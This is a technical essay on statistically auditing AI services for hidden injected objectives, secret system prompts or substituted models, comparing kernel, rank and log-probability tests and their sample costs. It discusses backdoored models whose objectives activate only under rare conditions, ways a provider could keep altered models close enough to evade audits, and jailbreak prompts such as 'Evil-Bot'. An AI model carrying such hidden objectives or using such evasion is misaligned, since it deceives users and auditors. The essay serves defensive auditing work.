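An auditor who has no particular brand in mind may want to test every brand on a list. With 1,000 brands and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 50 will look promoted even if the provider is promoting none of them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each brand then gets a rate of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the chance of even one false alarm across the whole list stays at or below 5%. This holds even when the tests are related, as they are here, since an answer that recommends one brand often leaves out another. The stricter rate raises 1.645 to 3.891:

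n = (3.891 + 0.842)² · 0.1126 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300 per model

Testing a thousand times as many hypotheses thus takes only 3.6 times as many answers, and the same answers can be used for every brand. Searching a million names would take about 10,700 answers. These figures are for a brand that starts at 5%, and at most 20 brands can start that high if each answer recommends one. With the same reward, detecting promotion of a brand that starts at 0.1% would take about 295,000 answers per model. Most brands on a long list start at such low rates, so the search will find promotion of the well-known ones and miss most of the rest.

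*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never has less power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the brands it flags. That suits a first screening, but I would want Holm's guarantee, or a fresh sample for the flagged brand alone, before anyone accused a company. Whichever method the auditor uses, they have to correct for every brand tested, including those left out of the final write-up.

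### Why whole texts are out of reach

It would be convenient to skip the choice of a measure and test whether the two models' answers differ in any way at all. Statisticians have worked out what this costs in the worst case. Let k be the number of possible outcomes, and let ε be the sum over all outcomes of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, considered a known distribution in which all k outcomes are equally likely, and showed that a reliable test needs a number of samples of the order of:

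√k / ε²

Paninski's test counts coincidences, meaning samples that land on the same outcome. With k possible outcomes, coincidences start to appear after about √k samples, as with shared birthdays in a classroom. They are rarest when all outcomes are equally likely, so too many of them indicate that the distribution is not uniform. Paninski also proved that any test needs at least this many samples, up to a constant factor.

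Valiant and Valiant showed in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing* that samples of this order are enough for any known distribution over k outcomes. Fewer are needed when a few outcomes hold most of the probability, and the uniform distribution is the hardest case. These results guarantee a correct verdict only two times in three. By a standard argument, repeating the test to reduce the chance of error to δ multiplies the number of samples by at most about ln(1/δ). *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) improves on this.

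With only two outcomes, as in the running-shoe example, the number of answers needed is manageable. The share of answers with a mention rises by 0.02 and the share without one falls by 0.02, so ε is 0.04 and √2/ε² is about 880. With 1,000 equally likely brands and the same ε, the formula gives about 20,000. Both figures leave out an unknown constant. The second is so large partly because the test must also catch a shift spread thinly over hundreds of brands, which the Bonferroni search would probably miss.

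For whole texts, the formula requires far more answers than anyone could collect. Gao and colleagues point out that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often ask for answers of about 250 tokens. That allows roughly 10¹²⁷⁷ different texts, so √k is about 10⁶³⁸. This worst case is too pessimistic, because most of these texts are gibberish that the model would almost never write. But even if the model chose between just two equally likely tokens at each step, √k would be about 4 × 10³⁷. Gao and colleagues also note that a small sample of long answers may contain no two identical texts, in which case a test that relies on exact matches can't work.

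More answers are needed if the reference model must be sampled as well. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number is then of the order of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √k/ε², whichever is larger. They also cite a result that matters more for audits, because an auditor usually wants to tolerate small differences, many of which have harmless causes. If the test has to tolerate small differences and report only large ones, the number of answers needed for a fixed ε rises to the order of k/ln k.

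Any practical test must therefore reduce each answer to a coarser measure, such as whether it names a brand or what score a judge model gives it. The test then misses any change that the measure doesn't capture. For example, an auditor who only counts mentions of shoe brands won't notice that a model has started to praise its maker's politics.

### Behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers

For rare behaviour, the number of answers needed just to see an example is already large. If a behaviour has probability p in each answer, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

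n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers with 95% probability takes about 30,000 answers, and an audit of 1,000 answers would miss it about 90% of the time. The 30,000 figure also follows from the KL rule, with the 5% chance of a miss as the error. If the reference model never behaves this way, D(P‖Q) is −ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly p.

One example of the behaviour does not establish that the models differ. Suppose the auditor collects equally many answers from both models and finds the behaviour only in the audited one. If the models were alike, each example would be equally likely to come from either. Four examples would all come from the audited model 1 time in 16, and five would 1 time in 32. The auditor therefore needs five examples to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. If the audited model shows the behaviour in 1 in 10,000 answers,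 the auditor needs about 67,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of finding at least five examples. One blatant example may still be enough for a human reader.

The probability p is an average over prompts, whose individual probabilities can differ enormously. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one example in n queries as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability for query i. They found that a few queries often account for much of the risk, so their method estimates pᵢ for each sampled query, takes the ten highest values, and extrapolates how the maximum will grow with more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

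This could save an auditor a lot of money, but Jones and colleagues calculated most of these probabilities from the model's token probabilities, which requires more than black-box access. They also assume that later queries resemble the ones already tested. For example, the forecast would miss an objective that activates only for one profession if nobody in the sample had that profession.

### Why repeated answers cannot replace new prompts

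Sending one good prompt 1,740 times can miss the difference between the models. Suppose the shoe brand comes up only in questions about marathons, a tenth of all shoe questions. The reference model names it in 50% of answers to those questions and the audited model in 70%, while neither names it in answers to the rest. The averages are still 5% and 7%. An auditor who picks one prompt at random has a 90% chance of getting no mentions from either model, however often the prompt is repeated. The other 10% of the time, the auditor finds a 20-point difference but has learned about only one question.

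Miller's formula shows how far repetition helps when both models get the same n prompts and answer each of them K times. Here δ is the shift the auditor wants to detect, and the 1.645 again makes the test one-sided:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

The σ² terms are the random variation among a model's answers to the same prompt, and repetition shrinks them. The term ω² is the variation between prompts in the true gap between the models, and repetition does nothing to it. In the marathon example, ω² is 0.0036 and the two σ² terms add up to 0.046:

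| Answers per prompt (K) | Prompts needed | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 770 |
| 10 | 127 | 1,270 |
| Unlimited | 56 | Unlimited |

Giving both models the same prompts cuts the number of answers from 1,740 to 770, because both name the brand on the same questions and this shared variation cancels out. Repeating each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the number of answers, and the audit still needs at least 56 prompts. The real minimum is probably somewhat higher, because the bell curve approximation is doubtful with so few prompts. Knowing which topic to test helps far more, as an auditor who asked only about marathons would need about 71 answers per model.

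Treating repeated answers as independent also causes false alarms. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With 20 prompts, 87 answers to each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 5.3, so the 1,740 answers are equivalent to about 330 independent ones. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

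The usual solution is to average the answers to each prompt and analyse the averages, or to resample whole prompts in a bootstrap. Both methods need enough groups (here, prompts), and *GYROval* puts the minimum at about 50. The same problem arises when the groups are models, as in a comparison with a panel. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's panels had only seven models, and *GYROval* reports that even with 11 to 20, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% is really 8% to 12%.

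### What a non-significant result excludes

A test with 80% power misses a real shift of the planned size one time in five, so a non-significant result does not rule out a difference. The auditor should also report the largest shift consistent with the data. For a one-sided 95% limit, this is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors.

Three audits without a significant result show why this matters:

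| Answers per model | Mentions: reference / audited | Observed rise | Largest rise still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 5 | 0 points | about 5 points |
| 1,740 | 87 / 87 | 0 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,740 | 87 / 105 | 1.0 point | 2.3 points |

Only the middle audit excludes the suspected rise of two points. The audit with 100 answers could not have excluded even a doubling of the brand's rate, although the two counts were identical. In the last audit, the data fit a two-point rise better than no rise, so it makes sense to collect more answers. The auditor should set the size of the larger sample in advance and run a new test on it, since checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-alarm rate.

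The 3/p rule can also be used in reverse, to put an upper limit on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared. If 30,000 independent answers contain no example, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, there could still be almost 100 cases daily.

These limits also apply only to the measure the auditor chose and to prompts like those in the sample. The models that Lamerton and Roger altered could pass even a very large audit of ordinary conversations. More answers of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not make the audit any more likely to meet the activation condition.

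## Testing whether two models' outputs differ

There are two main general-purpose tests for a difference between two models' answers. The kernel test of Gao and colleagues measures how similar the answers are to one another. The Rank-based Uniformity Test (the rank test) of Zhu and colleagues measures how typical each answer is of the reference model. An auditor can run either test without guessing what the provider has changed, but neither tests whether the change favors a particular party.

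### The kernel test

The auditor sends the same fixed set of prompts to both models, with the same sampling settings and length limit. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt, or about 250 answers from each model.

The test then compares the answers in pairs. A kernel k is a function that gives any two answers a similarity score. Let y and y′ be two reference answers to the same prompt, and z and z′ two answers from the audited model. The test calculates the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD:

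MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

E is the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the third measures how similar one model's answers are to the other's. If the models answer alike, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero.

The simplest kernel scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. It works when there are few possible answers, as in the single-token method of *One Token Is Enough* (2026), but long answers almost never repeat exactly. Gao and colleagues got their best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token:

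k(y, z) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = zᵢ]

The term 1[yᵢ = zᵢ] equals 1 if the two tokens at position i match and 0 otherwise. Padding makes short answers as long as the others. In one comparison, the Hamming kernel detected 4-bit quantization 93% of the time, while exact matching detected it 5% of the time.

Suppose an auditor asks for running shoes four times and gets these two-word answers:

| Reference model | Audited model |
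|---|---|
| try Brooks | try Nike |
| try Brooks | buy Nike |
| buy Brooks | try Nike |
| try Asics | try Brooks |

The reference model's answers form six pairs. One pair matches in both words, four match in one word and one matches in neither, so the average is 1 matching word per pair. Pairs of the audited model's answers also average 1. The 16 pairs that combine one answer from each model have 13 matches in total, an average of 0.8125. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.8125 = 0.375.

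A positive MMD could be due to chance. The permutation test checks this by ignoring which model wrote which answer. If the models are alike, every division of the eight answers into two groups of four was equally likely. Of the 70 such divisions, 20 have an MMD of 0.375 or more, so the p-value is 20/70, or about 0.29. That is no real evidence of a difference, even though the audited model named Nike three times and the reference model never did. If the reference model had answered "try Brooks" four times and the audited model "try Nike" four times, the MMD would be 2, and only 2 of the 70 divisions would reach it, giving a p-value of about 0.029.

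A real audit has too many possible divisions to list, so the software tries a random selection. An auditor who can easily sample the reference model can instead repeatedly draw two fresh sets of answers from it and see how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues used this method for their main results, and a smaller check with permutations gave similar power.

For a single prompt, the Hamming MMD can also be written in terms of how often each model puts token v at position i:

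MMD = Σᵢ Σᵥ [Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v)]²

The test can miss small changes in probability. Suppose a promoted brand rises from 5% to 7% at one position and a single competitor falls by the same amount. In this form, the MMD is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, compared with 2 for the complete switch from Brooks to Nike. Random variation at every other position adds noise. The kernel test is therefore poor at detecting this promotion, and an auditor who suspects it should count brand mentions instead.

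The Hamming kernel can't detect some changes because it ignores how words combine. Suppose the reference model answers "Brooks wins" half the time and "Nike loses" the other half, while the audited model answers "Nike wins" and "Brooks loses" equally often. Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the MMD is zero, even though the reference model favors Brooks and the audited model favors Nike. Real answers are longer, and such a reversal would probably produce other detectable differences, but an MMD of zero doesn't guarantee that two models are alike.

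### What the kernel test detects

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by lowering the numerical precision or adding a watermark. They used five open models, which continued short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages. With 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4%.

The median hides a lot of variation. The test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3 70B every time, but that of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, which is barely more than the false-alarm rate. It also assumes that the auditor can compare tokens. Commercial services often return only text, and comparing it character by character costs power. For Llama 3 8B, the detection rates were:

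| Change | Tokens, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 50 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantization | 93% | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit quantization | 79% | 30% | 96% |

An auditor who can see only the models' text should therefore plan for 50 answers per prompt rather than 10. By the paper's estimate, each of its commercial audits would still have cost less than $5 with 50 answers per prompt.

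The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to injected objectives. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama 3 8B on more Wikipedia text and another on computer code, using a small learning rate and 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected each version more than half the time on the Wikipedia prompts, so training on code had also changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles.

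Fine-tuning on one subject can leave traces in a model's outputs on others, so an auditor may detect tampering without knowing which subject the provider targeted. But the traces do not identify the subject, and harmless fine-tuning leaves them too. The experiment also updated the whole model, and a provider hiding an objective could train the model to stay close to the original on other subjects.

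A model that behaves normally in ordinary conversations can still be statistically distinguishable from its original. Lamerton and Roger's altered models diverged only slightly from the originals on such conversations, but divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.005 nats per token, a 50-token answer would diverge by 0.25 nats, and an ideal test with access to both distributions would need only about a dozen answers to tell the models apart. The kernel test doesn't have access to either distribution, so it would need far more.

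The test is least useful when the reference is a panel of other companies' models. Among 13 models, Gao and colleagues could tell almost every pair apart 100% of the time, and the only exceptions were pairs of Llama models. An auditor who used the test to compare DeepSeek with Claude would therefore get a significant result whether or not either model had a hidden objective. The test makes sense only when an honest provider's answers should match the reference, for instance because both models have the same weights.

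### The rank test

The rank test is for an auditor who can run the reference model. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the audited model and 100 from the reference model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that the auditor needs token probabilities from the reference model but only text from the audited service.

Zhu and colleagues score each answer by its log-rank. At every position, the reference model ranks every possible next token from most to least probable. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0. A three-token answer with two tokens ranked first and one ranked fourth scores (0 + 0 + ln 4)/3, or about 0.46. The researchers compared this score with four alternatives, including the answer's log-likelihood, and found that it best separated altered models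 from the originals.

The next step is to place the audited model's answer among the 100 reference answers:

r = (number with a lower score + U · number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the audited answer scores higher than 62 reference answers and ties with 4, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.64. When the two models are alike, the audited answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An altered model may write answers that the reference model finds less typical, which pushes r up. A lower temperature makes answers more typical, which pushes r down.

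The auditor repeats this for n prompts, sorts the values of r from lowest to highest, and checks whether they are evenly spread. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps between the sorted values and an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

With four prompts, the evenly spread values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these, so ω² is 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give an ω² of 0.61, which is above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45, so the test would report a difference.

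This design sends each prompt to the audited service only once, and the prompts can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A provider would find such an audit harder to recognise than one that sends the same 25 prompts repeatedly.

The rank test's drawback is that a single number for typicality leaves out most of an answer's content. Suppose the provider moves 2% of recommendations from the reference model's third choice of brand to its fourth. In a 30-token answer, this changes the mean log-rank by (ln 4 − ln 3)/30, or about 0.01, and the other 98% of answers don't change. The test would almost certainly miss this shift. Opposite shifts on different prompts can also cancel out, because the test pools the values of r.

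### How power depends on the change

A dishonest provider may send only some queries to an altered model. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured each test's power at every share of altered queries, from none to all, and reported the area under the resulting curve. Power normally rises with the share, so a test with an area of 0.39 would catch a fully altered service more than 39% of the time. A useless test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have an area of 0.05, the bottom of the scale.

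The areas for the two tests, with 100 queries to the audited service, were:

| Change | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

Both tests easily detected the hidden system prompts, which were jailbreaks such as "Evil-Bot" that push a model to drop its safety rules. These prompts change the tone and content of nearly every answer. A prompt that asked the model to mention a certain shoe brand where it fits would change far less, so I'd expect the tests to have less power against it. The rank test did no better than chance on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, with an area of 0.049.

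The researchers also fine-tuned two small models, each on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data and had a larger area than the kernel test in every fine-tuning setup. It responded to both harmless and harmful training, which fits what Gao and colleagues found with code.

The comparison somewhat favors the rank test. Both tests sent the same number of queries to the audited service, but the rank test also used 10,000 answers from the reference model. The kernel test had only 10 prompts with 10 answers each, and Gao and colleagues found that it gains power from having more prompts. An auditor who has the reference model's weights can easily generate reference answers, so in that case the comparison is fair enough. If the model is closed, the auditor cannot run the rank test, because computing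 log-ranks requires the reference model's probabilities. The kernel test needs only text from both models, so it can compare a reseller with the official service.

### A missing space

The most useful result in Zhu and colleagues' paper may have been unintended. They compared Mistral 7B running on their own hardware with the same model on Hugging Face's commercial service. The kernel test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test reported one in only 19% of trials.

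The cause was a space at the start of each answer, which the service left out and the reference model kept. The kernel test compared characters by position, so one missing character at the start shifted all the others out of line. For example, "try Brooks" matches an identical copy at all ten positions, but if one copy has a space in front, the two match only where one "o" lines up with the other. When the researchers restored the space, the kernel test's detection rate fell to 0.21.

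The test had correctly detected a difference between the outputs, but a missing space is not an injected objective, and the p-value did not indicate the cause. A larger sample would only have made the result more significant. An auditor should therefore read some of the answers, remove differences in formatting and rerun the test before looking for a hidden objective.

Serving software can also change a model's outputs, and its effects are harder to see than those of formatting. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared benchmark results for the same weights under different serving software. Even with randomness switched off, results from the popular program vLLM differed significantly from the baseline in 10 of 33 comparisons, and results from Ollama in 20. With each program's default settings, the counts rose to 22 and 27. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026)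 traces such effects to hidden defaults and accumulated rounding differences, and finds them especially strong in reasoning models, where one early difference can alter the whole chain of thought.

### A hidden prompt can be a false alarm or a finding

System prompts are a harder case than formatting. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared each of five small open models with itself under three different system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The kernel test reported a difference in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and the rank test in 8. Even with the single space, the kernel test reported a difference for three of the five models.

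Wang and colleagues want to know whether a provider serves the model it advertises, so they count all of these as false alarms, since the weights were the same. Someone looking for an injected objective should count them differently, because a hidden system prompt is one of the easiest ways to inject one and a test that detects it is useful. However, the test responds just as readily to a harmless prompt.

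The paper's own test doesn't measure most of what a system prompt changes. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and records which one the model calls. It compares how often the two models choose each tool across 20 such situations, with 50 calls in each. Exact matching works well as a kernel because there are only a few possible outcomes. The test found a difference in all 630 pairs of different models, but in only 1 of 15 comparisons in the system-message experiment.

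That stability is useful for checking a model's identity, but a pass is not evidence against an injected objective, because a prompt that praised one brand of shoes probably wouldn't change which calendar tool the model chose. But if a provider had an interest in one of the tools on offer, a shift toward that tool would be direct evidence of favoritism.

An auditor can also check for hidden prompts easily by counting a prompt's tokens independently and comparing the result with the count that many services report. A constant surplus in the reported count suggests that the provider has added text. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints (individual models offered by particular hosts) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and found that 44% deviated from the model's official prompt format. Some differed by a single token, which is too short for an instruction, but one of the endpoints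 they examined more closely had 25 extra tokens.

### Audits of commercial services

In the best-known audit, Gao and colleagues checked Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The kernel test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, all four of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one of Fireworks'. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said they shared no results with any audited company before publication.

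Some deviations were surprisingly large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity version's answers also seemed less varied. When asked to continue a passage about a book, it gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples. A deviation did not always mean worse performance. Amazon's Llama 3 8B failed the audit but solved slightly more coding tasks than Meta's weights, 19% against 17%. These results are from 2024 and are no guide to the same companies' services today.

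Two later audits found differences even more often. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They ran the kernel test on three resellers, with the official services as the reference. They found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons (19 of 22 for one reseller, 14 for another and 7 for the third).

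They also checked the test on six endpoints whose true models they knew. It falsely flagged endpoints that served the claimed model 4.67% of the time, close to the intended 5%, but it missed 18.67% of substitutions. It missed 18% even when GLM-4-9B, a small model from another company, replaced GPT-5. Gao and colleagues detected swapped models almost perfectly, but that result evidently doesn't hold in every setup.

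Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that passing the kernel test does not certify that a provider is serving a model faithfully. On competition mathematics questions, the test found no difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and any of the three resellers' versions. On medical exam questions, however, the official model scored 83.82% and the resellers' versions only about 37%. An audit that asked about mathematics could also miss an injected objective about medicines.

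In the other audit, Wang and colleagues tested nine OpenRouter endpoints against the open weights. The kernel test flagged eight, the rank test seven and the tool test two. Five of the nine endpoints had extra prompt tokens, and the kernel test flagged all five. But it also flagged three of the four without extra tokens, so hidden prompts cannot explain all the flags, and nobody outside the companies knows what these endpoints were running.

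When a test flags eight services out of nine, a flag by itself is weak evidence of anything malicious. These tests are reasonable for screening because they take few resources to run, but most of an audit's work comes after a flag.

### Allowing for honest variation

An auditor could reduce the number of flags by widening the null hypothesis to cover more of the ways an honest provider might run the model. Gao and colleagues allowed only two levels of precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allowed 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words. Its test reports a difference only if the result exceeds the threshold for every configuration.

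The wider null hypothesis solves the problem of false alarms, but the tests can then miss real substitutions. In the main comparison, a provider answered 10% of requests with a different model and the auditor sent 200 requests. Versions of the kernel test and the rank test adapted to the wider null hypothesis both had zero power. A legitimate change of temperature can shift the results more than a 10% substitution does, so a threshold high enough to allow the temperature change also misses the substitution.

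Mei and colleagues propose a test to tell whether answers came from another model or from the reference model with different but legitimate sampling settings. It runs each answer through the reference model and measures how surprising the tokens are, compared with the model's own typical output. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the test first adjusts the reference model's temperature until the average answer is about as surprising as expected. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, which are likely to come from another model.

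Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. The power to detect a 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The choice of configurations matters a great deal. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

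The results for injected objectives are mixed. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A hidden prompt can therefore be detectable even after the auditor has allowed for considerable legitimate variation. But the test had trouble with models similar to the advertised one. When the substitute was the previous release, served from the developer's own platform, the test's power with long answers never exceeded 7%. A lightly fine-tuned copy could be even more similar to the advertised model than the previous release was.

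The method also checks whether each answer, taken alone, is unusual for the reference model. If the reference model recommends a brand 5% of the time, a single answer recommending that brand is not unusual. Raising the share to 7% may not increase the number of unusual answers, so the method can miss the change.

### Tests on features of the text

Another approach is to measure properties of the text that a person can interpret. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, calculated features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary for each answer. They compared the models on one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

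D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of the reference model's answers with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share for the audited model. D is the largest gap between F(x) and G(x) at any x. If 40% of the reference model's answers but 25% of the audited model's had at most 100 words, and the gap was no larger at any other length, D would be 0.15.

Such features can separate different models, but they need large samples to detect small changes. Dima and colleagues compared mixtures of 22,000 texts from two OpenAI models using perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another language model. The test detected a difference when the newer model's share of the texts was 1% in one mixture and 5% in the other, but not when the shares were 0% and 1%. An auditor who tests a dozen features also has to correct for running a dozen tests.

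A significant difference in sentiment shows whether the audited model has become more positive or more negative, while the kernel and rank tests show only that something differs. Dima and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction could tilt the sentiment of a set of reviews even though each review looks ordinary. If the auditor measures sentiment separately for each brand, the test comes much closer to showing whom the difference favors.

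## Detecting a change in a model already in service

An auditor without a separate reference model can record how a service answers today and check regularly whether that has changed. This can expose a provider who injects an objective into a model already in use, but the checks have to be frequent and therefore cheap. Running the kernel test every hour would cost about $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*), and an auditor may want to watch hundreds of models.

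A check that takes much less computation is to request a single token in reply to a meaningless prompt. This can work because fine-tuning on one subject usually affects answers on others, and the system prompt is part of the input for every answer. A provider who tunes a chatbot to promote a shoe brand will probably also slightly change its response to the letter "x", so an auditor could detect the change without meeting the activation condition.

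### Tracking log-probabilities

In log-probability tracking, the auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token. The service returns the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest first tokens. Rounding makes these numbers vary a little between identical requests. The auditor therefore repeats the request, 10 times in the main experiments, and compares averages:

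S = (1/m) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens returned, aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the earlier sample, and bᵢ is its average in the later one. If a token is missing from one reply, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Suppose the service returns three tokens whose average log-probabilities move from −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 to −0.56, −1.52 and −2.33. S is then (0.06 + 0.08 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.057. If random divisions of the replies seldom give an S above 0.02, this is strong evidence of a change. The first token's probability has fallen only from 61% to 57%, and an auditor who could see only the sampled tokens would need about 1,200 of them to detect that fall with 80% power, even if the auditor knew the old probability exactly.

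Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find the smallest change each method can detect. They took five open models and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
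|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Kernel test | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking consistently detected even a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation with GPT-4. The training had no unusual subject that would make it easy to spot. Injecting an objective would normally take far more than one step.

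The method had more trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On one small model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could well use LoRA to inject an objective, though probably with a higher learning rate than the very low one in this benchmark. TinyChange contains no changes to system prompts, so it gives no direct evidence about one of the easiest ways to inject an objective. Wang and colleagues reported that the kernel test reacted to a single space, which is at least indirect evidence about such changes.

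### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. For the rest, members of the same group developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. B3IT needs only the output tokens and relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie, or almost tie, as the most likely next token.

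Such prompts can greatly raise the signal-to-noise ratio on which the best possible test depends. For a language model, Chauvin and colleagues show that the square of this ratio is:

SNR²(h) = (1/T²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

T is the temperature, and h is the direction in which the change moves the weights. The matrix J describes how the logits (the tokens' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) respond to the weights. Σ measures how much the sampled token varies between draws. For a small change of size ε and n answers, the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with probability about Φ(1.645 − ε · √n · SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

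With only two possible tokens, the formula becomes SNR² = d² · p(1 − p)/T², where p is the first token's probability, d is how fast the change moves the gap between the two logits, and T is the temperature. Lowering T increases 1/T², but if one token has a higher logit, its probability approaches 100% and p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows. If the logits are equal, p stays at one half, so SNR² grows in proportion to 1/T².

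The paper's phase-transition theorem generalises this. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. As T approaches zero:

- if k = 1, SNR²(h) approaches zero
- if k ≥ 2, SNR²(h) grows without limit for almost every direction h

For a numerical example, suppose an edit raises the first token's logit by 0.02 relative to the second. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the edit, with SNR² calculated for d = 1:

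| Temperature | Tied tokens | SNR² | First token ahead by 1 | SNR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 0.25 | 73.1% → 73.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55% | 25 | 99.995% → 99.996% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88% | 2,500 | 100% → 100% | almost 0 |

An auditor would need about 62,000 answers to the tied prompt to detect the edit with 80% power at a temperature of 1, but only about a dozen at 0.01.

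The researchers found many prompts that behave like ties, although exact ties should almost never occur because logits can take any value. They attribute this to rounding and random variation in inference. The auditor searches for these prompts by sending very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keeps those whose output token varies. Three draws from a true tie agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the search misses some border inputs. A fourth draw would be worthwhile only if more than 75% of the candidates were border inputs.

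The auditor then samples the model's answer to each border input 50 times as a reference, and sends the same input again at every later check. The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. With two tied tokens and only three new answers, this rule gives a false alarm on each prompt at least 25% of the time. With ten new answers, the new sample misses one of the two tokens only 0.2% of the time.

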